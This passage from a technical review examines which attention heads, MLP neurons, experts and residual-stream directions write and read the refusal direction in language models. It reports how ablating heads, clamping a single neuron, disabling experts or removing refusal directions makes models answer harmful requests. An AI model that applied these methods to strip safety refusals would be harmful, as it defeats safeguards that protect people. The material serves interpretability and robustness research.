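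It is less certain which experts are responsible. *SAFEx* (2025) looked for experts that the router often selects for harmful requests but not for jailbreak versions of them. To avoid chance results, it kept only experts that ranked highly in all of several prompt samples. It then prevented the router from selecting them.

| Model | Experts disabled | Routed experts in the model | Refusal rate, before → after |
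|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 6,144 | 93.6% → 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 5 | 1,440 | 87.4% → 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 1,728 | 85.2% → 64.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 256 | 70.8% → 51.2% |

A drop of 20 to 22 percentage points is large for so few experts, but each model still refused most of what it had refused before. *SAFEx* reports no results for disabling random experts. The closest thing to a control was disabling 15 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that were chosen without the repeated sampling, which lowered refusal by only 7 points. So the selection method matters, but it didn't exclude experts that are just as active on harmless requests. Disabling a generally useful expert could disrupt refusal along with many other behaviors.

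*SAFEx* describes a second group of experts, which the router often selects for both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. Probes on their outputs distinguished harmful from harmless prompts better than probes on randomly chosen experts nearby. The study treats these experts as detecting harm and the disabled ones as controlling the response. This resembles the division between harmfulness and refusal in standard models, but the evidence is weaker because an expert can carry information about harm without the model using it.

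A more basic problem with counting how often the router selects an expert is that harmful and harmless requests differ in topic. *RASET* (2026) separated refusal from topic by taking harmless coding and translation tasks and adding an instruction to refuse. The instruction barely changed the routing, but routing differed a lot between coding and translation, even when both included the instruction. An expert that the router favors on harmful requests may therefore specialize in a topic such as chemistry or computer security. However, refusing a harmless task on instruction may not work like refusing a harmful one, so the result doesn't rule out experts that specialize in refusing harmful requests.

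Marbut and colleagues instead made each expert process every token, whether or not the router would have selected it, and took the difference between its average outputs on harmful and harmless prompts. Subtracting the best single expert's vector had on average 78% of the effect of subtracting the direction from the whole stream. This figure fell to 54% when the expert had to come from the layer that worked best for the whole stream, and using all the selected experts in that layer gave 61%. The rest presumably comes from attention and earlier layers, whose writes bypass the experts.

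These percentages don't measure how much of the refusal direction each expert writes. An expert receives a residual stream that may already contain the direction, so its output can reflect what other components wrote. Subtracting the expert's vector can suppress refusal, but this doesn't show that the expert normally causes refusal.

Looking at the experts that the router selected more often on harmful prompts was also a poor way to predict which vectors would work. These experts did reliably better than randomly chosen ones only in GPT-OSS. Even there, the router spreads its weight so evenly that the top expert gets only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so being ranked first means little.

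System prompts that told the model to refuse harmful requests made expert vectors less effective. In the layer chosen for the whole stream, expert vectors recovered 76% of the full effect without a system prompt and 46% with one. Marbut and colleagues suggest that experts hold refusal learned in training, while attention brings in refusal instructions from the prompt. This would fit the role of attention heads in standard models, but the researchers did not test attention separately.

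### What outsiders can't test

The effect of removing the refusal direction has been the easiest part of the account to check in current open models, and Young checked it in Qwen3.8, Gemma 4, OLMo 3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2. But none of the mixture-of-experts studies above measures how much each head and expert contributes to the direction on ordinary requests, as researchers have done for heads and MLP layers in standard chat models. The studies also don't test whether routers read the direction. Researchers could test this by removing r̂ from the router's input but not the experts', then checking whether expert selection and the refusal rate change.

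Much of the evidence on reasoning models comes from the R1 distills, which have no documented safety training of their own. Yamaguchi and colleagues warn that distilled models may copy the form of deliberation without its function, so findings about them may not transfer to models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

Outsiders can't run most of these tests on closed models, because probing, patching and steering require access to activations, which companies don't offer to the public. Even the test that fixes a chain of thought and resamples the answer requires the exact reasoning text, and Yang, Meier and colleagues note that proprietary models don't show it unaltered. Marbut and colleagues included GPT-OSS-20B because they expect it to share important features of its safety training with OpenAI's closed models. Their expectation is plausible, but only someone with access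 to the closed models' activations could check whether the same components write the refusal direction.

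## How localized are the write and read pathways?

Some researchers trace refusal to a few attention heads or even a single neuron, while others find that no single component matters much. Part of the disagreement is about the word "localized", which can mean at least four things:

- Concentration: a few components write most of the refusal direction.
- Necessity: the model stops refusing without a few particular components.
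- Sufficiency: a few components can make the model refuse while the rest behave as they do on harmless requests.
- Generality: the same components serve every kind of refusal.

None of these guarantees the others. Suppose that on harmful requests one head writes 2.0 units of the refusal direction and ten other components write 0.2 each, for a total of 4.0, and that none of them writes any on harmless requests. The head writes half of the direction, but whether it is necessary or sufficient depends on how much of the direction the model needs before it refuses:

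| Amount needed for refusal | Harmful request without the head (2.0 units left) | Harmless request with only the head's write added (2.0 units) | The head is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Refusal | Refusal | Sufficient but not necessary |
| 3.0 | Answer | Answer | Necessary but not sufficient |

Whether a group of components is necessary or sufficient for refusal therefore depends on the readers as well as the writers. In Gemma 2B, for example, Tan measured about 11 units on harmful prompts and 4 on harmless ones, with clear refusals starting at about 6. If the same threshold applies to both kinds of prompt, which is only approximately true, removing a group stops refusal only if the group supplies more than 5 of the 7 extra units, while adding its output to a harmless prompt causes refusal if it supplies at least 2. In such a model, small groups will often be sufficient and rarely necessary,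 as Arditi and Obeso found for their six heads in Llama-2.

### Why one direction can have many writers

The refusal direction is a single direction, but any attention head or MLP layer can write along it. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a later component receives the same 4 units whether one head wrote them all or twenty heads wrote 0.2 each. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to concentrate the writing in a few components. If several heads can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and writing more along the direction makes the desired refusal more likely, training pushes all of them to write more. A component can contribute without specializing in refusal, because its output can lie partly along r̂ and partly along directions that serve other purposes.

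Reblitz-Richardson's ranking of heads in OLMo-3-7B fits this reasoning. Some heads there write much more of the refusal direction than others, but more than a handful contribute. Because many components write the direction, directional ablation can also stop refusal in models where removing a few heads does not.

### Disabling single attention heads

The best-known evidence that individual heads matter comes from *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024), in which Zhou, Yu and colleagues disabled heads in Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B in two ways. The first, which they call undifferentiated attention, forces a head to attend equally to every token available to it, so the head still copies information but only as an average over those tokens. The second shrinks the head's output almost to zero, which is close to removing the head.

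For each harmful request, Zhou and colleagues flattened the attention of one head, choosing the head whose flattening most changed the model's next-token probabilities. This raised the share of harmful requests answered from 4% to 64% in Llama-2 and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna. Using one fixed head for a whole dataset worked about as well in Llama-2, with increases of 63 and 58 percentage points on two datasets. They also flattened each of Llama-2's 1,024 heads in turn, and most made a negligible difference. This control shows that flattening a head doesn't generally disrupt refusal.

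Shrinking heads' outputs had much less effect. When Zhou and colleagues shrank the outputs of up to five heads chosen for a whole dataset, the share of requests answered rose by at most 3 percentage points. When they instead chose three heads separately for each request, the share rose by 32 and 41 points on the two datasets. So a small group of heads can be necessary for refusing a particular request, but the group seems to differ between requests.

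Zhou and colleagues conclude that the important heads extract information about harm through their attention, and that removing a head's output has little effect because other parts of the model are redundant. But a head with flattened attention writes an unusual mixture of everything in the prompt, which may interfere with refusal in ways that the head normally never does. If the model can refuse without the head's output, the flattening result shows that one malfunctioning head can stop refusal, but it doesn't show that refusal depends on the head. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) found a similar contrast in three other models. Removing up to 20 "safety heads" changed at most one refusal per model, although attacks that redirected such heads' attention could succeed. But the paper chose these heads by how much they attended to a safety prompt, so they may not write much of the refusal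 direction.

The scoring and the prompt format also affect how to interpret the 64% figure. Zhou and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a long list, and counted very short or repetitive replies as harmless. Much of the gibberish therefore counted as a failed attempt, which makes the figure more credible. When they flattened more than about three heads, the measured effect fell because the model produced nonsense. Phrase matching is still a weak point, although Young cites a comparison in which it differed from a GPT-4 judge by only 0.2 to 5.5 points on unmodified models. This suggests that large errors may arise mainly after researchers alter a model. Language models fine-tuned as judges agree with people much better, with a kappa of about 0.81.

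For most tests, Zhou and colleagues used a plain query-and-answer format instead of Llama-2's chat template. The model normally writes the refusal direction at the template tokens, so the plain format may have tested a weaker form of refusal. With the official template and a system prompt, flattening raised the share of requests answered from 0 to just over 30%. Flattening only slightly reduced the model's performance on five general reasoning and comprehension tasks, so the increase is not simply a result of general damage to the model.

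More recent searches have found less evidence of localization. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that no single head or attention layer was necessary for refusal. When each of 40 attention layers was removed in turn, only removing the first reduced refusal by 30 points or more, from 100% to 69% of 16 prompts, and the replies scored only 0.69 for coherence. The study uses a helpful standard for such tests, which is that an intervention should turn refusals into coherent, harmful answers without doing similar damage to harmless replies. It did not test MLP layers.

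A negative result can also occur because the metric is already at its limit. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that accuracy near its maximum is too coarse to register some effects, and the same applies to refusal rates.

### Safety neurons and safety-critical weights

An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons. Each one computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. Neurons are much smaller and more numerous than heads, so a small percentage of them can still be a large number.

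In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that change most when a model learns to be safe. They trained three models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma) to follow instructions, then trained a copy of each to avoid harmful replies. They ranked neurons by how much their activations differed between the two versions. They then tested the top 20,000 (2.9% to 5.7% of all neurons) by copying their activations from the safety-trained version into the instruction-only version at every step of its reply.

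According to Chen and colleagues, this recovered over 90% of the safety-trained version's performance, as scored by a separate model. Copying the same number of random neurons from each layer had no effect, and the models' ability to predict ordinary text barely changed. These are strong controls. But the 90% seems to compare final scores without allowing for how safe the model was beforehand. In Gemma, the score on the main test set was −8.2 before patching, −12.6 after it and −13.6 in the safety-trained version, where lower is safer. The patched score is 93% of the safety-trained one, but the neurons supplied only 81% of the improvement:

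(12.6 − 8.2) / (13.6 − 8.2) = 0.81

By the same calculation, they accounted for 71 to 82% of the improvement on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests.

The experiment tests whether the neurons are sufficient for safer behavior, not whether they are necessary. It also can't show that neurons matter more than heads, because Chen and colleagues used a training method that could only rescale activations in the MLP layers, so any learned change had to start there. Many of the same neurons were also important for helpfulness, but with different activations. Chen and colleagues suggest this is why training a model to be safer can make it less helpful.

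*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) looked for individual weights and weight combinations that are critical for safety. Zhou and colleagues compared that method with their own on Llama-2-7B-chat. The 2024 paper's method changed about 5% of the weights and made the model answer 73% of harmful requests, while theirs flattened three heads, changing 0.018% of the weights, and made it answer 72%. However, the number of altered weights is a poor measure of localization, because altering a few weights in an early head can change the input to every later layer.

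Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested necessity and sufficiency separately in *SafeSeek*. They trained a mask that switches components on or off. In one search, they looked for a small set of components whose removal makes the model answer harmful requests. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Components removed | Harmful replies | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
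| None | 0.8% | 69.7% |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 64.2% |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 64.2% |
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 59.3% |

A small fraction of the neurons had more effect than a much larger fraction of the heads, and did less damage to general knowledge. Replies counted only if a classifier judged them harmful, so gibberish can't explain the result. The combined set also worked on a different collection of requests, where harmful replies rose from 7.9% to 81.5%.

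However, the search was designed to find the removal that best produces compliance, so it could select components that normally have little to do with refusal but whose absence pushes the model toward an answer. The main comparison is with the intact model, not with a model missing the same number of random components. The results are therefore better evidence that a small change can stop refusal than that refusal normally depends on these components.

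Yu and colleagues' evidence for sufficiency is weaker. When they kept only 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons, the model gave no harmful replies, but the same would be true of a model that could no longer write sensible text. In another experiment, they found that a variant of their method appeared to succeed only because the model had collapsed. To establish sufficiency, they would have to show that a model with only the retained components refuses harmful requests fluently and still answers harmless ones. The removed and retained sets also contain different numbers of heads, so no single set passed both tests.

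Refusal also depends on a small set of neurons more in some models than in others. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026), disabling 0.1% of MLP activations cut refusal from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B but only from 90% to 58% in Qwen2.5-3B. Across four Llama models, it cut refusal by an average of 54 percentage points. The altered models reportedly still wrote coherent and useful replies, but a rating of how far replies complied with harmful requests rose by an average of only 6% in the Llama models, versus 31% in the Qwen models. Many of the Llama replies that no longer counted as refusals would therefore presumably be little help in causing harm.

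### Can one neuron control refusal?

*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) makes the most extreme claim of localization. In each of seven Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the researchers found one MLP neuron that could stop refusal. Changing it made the models answer an average of 91.7% of harmful requests, compared with 93.1% when the refusal direction was removed from the whole network. A judge counted only coherent replies, and a separate safety classifier gave similar results.

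Kazemi and colleagues did not simply remove the neuron. They held its activation at a value with the opposite sign and several times the normal size. A small example shows why this matters. Suppose that a harmful request produces 4.0 units of the refusal direction and that the model needs 3.0 to refuse. One neuron has an activation of 4 and writes 0.1 units for each unit of activation, so it supplies 0.4 of the total:

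| Neuron's activation | Neuron's write | Total | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (normal) | 0.4 | 4.0 | Refusal |
| 0 (removed) | 0.0 | 3.6 | Refusal |
| −20 (forced) | −2.0 | 1.6 | Answer |

The forced neuron cancels much of what the other components write, even though it normally supplies only a tenth of the direction. Real neurons may also act along other directions, but the example shows that a neuron can be sufficient to stop refusal without being necessary for refusal. It doesn't show that the neuron is sufficient to cause refusal. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that safety is not robustly distributed, which is reasonable as a claim about how easily an intervention can break refusal but doesn't establish how many components normally produce it.

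In Qwen3-14B, two more neurons could each stop refusal alone. We would expect this if many neurons can cancel the direction when forced far enough. The intervention lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 8.8 points, and by 18.2 in the 70-billion-parameter model. A gentler version that depended on the neuron's normal response to each prompt was almost as effective and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points on average, so general damage to the model can't explain most of the result.

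The neurons seem to have some connection with refusal in normal operation. On a test with misleadingly worded harmless prompts, the activation of the Llama-3.1-8B neuron distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with a score of 0.969, close to Llama Guard 3's 0.975 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The neuron was active at the template tokens after a question about murdering someone, but not after one about "a murder of crows". In four Qwen3 models, the neurons already separated most harmful prompts from harmless ones before chat training.

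To show that a neuron is necessary, researchers need to replace its activation with a normal value and compare the effect with suitable controls. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, does this well. It replaces each candidate's activation with an average and compares the effect with that of 300 other neurons from similar layers. It then repeats the search to find backup neurons that self-repair would otherwise hide.

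### Cones of refusal directions

The studies above measure how many components matter, while Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) ask how many directions matter in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They searched for directions directly, rather than by comparing average activations, and looked for three properties: adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, removing it makes the model answer harmful ones, and removing it leaves replies to harmless requests almost unchanged.

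They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A refusal cone consists of every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with each λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

where the vectors b are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The λ values can't be negative, because subtracting one of the vectors would work against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and removed them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although the least effective directions got worse as dimensions were added. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions, possibly because their residual streams have more room: 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter model compared with 1,536 in the smallest.

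A model with a cone of refusal directions may still have only one refusal mechanism. Suppose a harmful request produces 2 units each of the directions b₁ and b₂, and later components add these amounts and cause refusal if the total is above 3. Removing either direction leaves only 2 units, so the model answers. Adding enough of either to a harmless request makes the model refuse. Both directions and the mixtures between them therefore count as refusal directions, even though the same later components read them all.

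Two perpendicular directions can also affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a direction perpendicular to the difference in means, the activations in later layers also aligned less with the difference in means. Later components presumably read the first direction and write the second. The researchers therefore define a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged in every layer.

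They found several directions that approximately meet this condition. Each was usually less effective than the one before, but better than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, removing each additional direction stopped more refusals, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference in means. Removing differences in means from several layers brought no such gain. This is the best evidence here for more than one mechanism, because directions acting through the same mechanism should have added little to each other. An adversarial suffix could also weaken the first independent direction, so a prompt can affect it without researchers changing the model's activations.

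A search of this kind finds directions that can control refusal, whether or not the model normally uses them. The target replies that guided the search came from adding or removing the ordinary refusal direction, which may have limited how different the results could be. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge using the same target replies for every direction as a limitation. Damage to other abilities seems a smaller concern. Removing their optimized direction from Gemma 2 2B lowered its TruthfulQA score, which measures resistance to common misconceptions, from 55.8 to 51.4, while removing the difference-in-means direction lowered it to 47.8.

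Independent directions don't require separate components to write them either. The head in the first section that output (1, 2) wrote 2.2 units along (0.6, 0.8) and also 0.4 units along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). One head can therefore write several refusal directions at once. Many heads can also write the same direction. Wollschläger and colleagues did not trace which components write each direction, so their results don't show how localized the writing is.

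### Do all kinds of refusal share a direction?

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, for example because a request is too vague or asks for something they can't do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* measured a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma 2 9B, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

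Steering along these directions has similar effects partly because, at the reported strengths, it made the models refuse almost every request, harmful or harmless. Removing the directions is more informative. After the researchers removed the direction for harmful requests, models still refused 30 to 50% of the requests that were unclear or beyond their abilities. In another test, on a pool of many kinds of requests, removing the direction for a single kind usually stopped fewer than 20% of refusals, while removing a direction measured from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 87% in Qwen, 70% in Llama 3 and 81% in Gemma 2.

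The mixed direction's success suggests that different kinds of refusal share a common part. The weaker results for single kinds could mean that each kind also has its own mechanism, or just that each direction also reflects the topic and wording of its requests. If a measured direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the common part, removing it removes only 0.5² = 25% of the common part. Mixing many kinds of request averages out much of the topic. The pooled result for the main safety direction is also surprisingly low, at 1.8% in Gemma 2, given that removing a direction for harmful requests nearly eliminated safety refusals in the study's other test.

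Better-matched prompts give a higher similarity. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* used 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and form. In each set, the model should refuse one prompt for lack of knowledge and another for safety, and the other two are answerable versions. In six models, the two refusal directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they were most alike. Some of the difference between kinds of refusal in the 11-category study may therefore come from the prompts, although the two studies also compare different kinds of refusal.

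The study reports that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along their common direction. This sounds like further evidence, but it follows from the cosine similarities. For two directions of length 1 with cosine similarity c, each has a projection of

√((1 + c) / 2)

onto the direction halfway between them. Even perpendicular directions would score 0.71. A more independent result comes from classifiers. One trained to recognize safety refusals correctly classified 80 to 86% of the knowledge prompts, where chance is 50%, while one trained on knowledge refusals got only 58 to 63% of the safety prompts right. What the two kinds share is evidently easier to learn from safety refusals.

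The directions diverged mostly in the last layers. In those layers of a Llama model, the common direction promoted words such as "sorry", and the difference between the two directions separated words like "illegal" and "privacy" from words like "presently". The study concludes that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. Removing the ten heads that wrote the most of a direction specific to knowledge refusals weakened that direction much more than removing random heads did. This experiment measured the strength of the direction but not whether the model refused, so it is evidence that a few heads write much of the direction, but it doesn't show that refusal depends on them.

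Intervening on a small group of components can also affect refusals of many kinds of harmful request, but this doesn't show that those components normally contribute to refusing every kind. The neurons that Kazemi and colleagues identified in four Qwen3 models respond most strongly to sexual or age-restricted material in ordinary text, yet forcing them to an extreme value stopped refusals on a wide range of topics.

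### Training can spread refusal out

Training may affect how localized refusal is. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) argues that current training leaves safety dependent on a small subset of heads. It proposes disabling heads during training so that others learn to support refusal. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) applies a similar idea to neurons. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained this way, the researchers pruned the neurons most important for refusal, searched again and found that others had taken over. The model still refused after the next round of pruning.

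Developers can also train models to withstand the loss of the refusal direction itself. Young cites one study in which training against its removal cut the success of this attack on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. In another, models trained with the direction removed at random learned to rebuild refusal, and attack success fell by about 95%. We may therefore learn little about one model by searching for refusal components in another with different safety training, even if the two have the same architecture. And if a model keeps refusing after its main writers are removed, those writers may still have mattered before their removal.

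### Are readers more localized than writers?

For the components that read the direction, most of the evidence comes from the steering experiments and patching tests described earlier:

| Sense | Writers | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Ten heads account for 45% of the writing in OLMo-3-7B | Not measured for ordinary requests |
| Necessity | Llama-2 still refuses harmful requests without six of its writers | None of 15 late heads was necessary for refusing harmful requests in a Llama model |
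| Sufficiency | The same six heads can cause refusal when their outputs are doubled | A subset of connections reproduces most of the effect of an added vector |
| Generality | Different kinds of refusal share part of their direction, but its writers for each kind are unknown | Different steering vectors act through mostly the same connections, but only for harmful content |

Removing a writer reduces how much of the direction every later component receives, whereas removing a reader doesn't change what other readers receive unless they depended on its output. Suppose 4.0 units of the direction reach ten readers, and each reader adds 0.5 to the logit of "sorry". Removing one reader lowers the logit by 0.5. Removing a writer that contributed 2.0 of those units halves the input to all ten readers and, if they respond in proportion, lowers the logit by 2.5. A single late reader should therefore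 be necessary less often than a large early writer, even if reading and writing are concentrated in equally few components.

This argument doesn't apply to a reader that passes the signal on to many others. A middle MLP layer could read the direction, write more of it, and so affect every later reader. Many of the neurons in the studies above may both read and write the direction, but changing a neuron's output can't show what it reads.

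It is also unclear whether the same components read the refusal direction in every kind of refusal. Cheng and colleagues compared the connections that different steering vectors act through, but all of those vectors came from refusals of harmful requests. If a model computes the decision to refuse before the reason for it, knowledge and safety refusals should share more readers in the middle layers than near the end. Repeating the comparison with a direction for each kind of refusal would test this.
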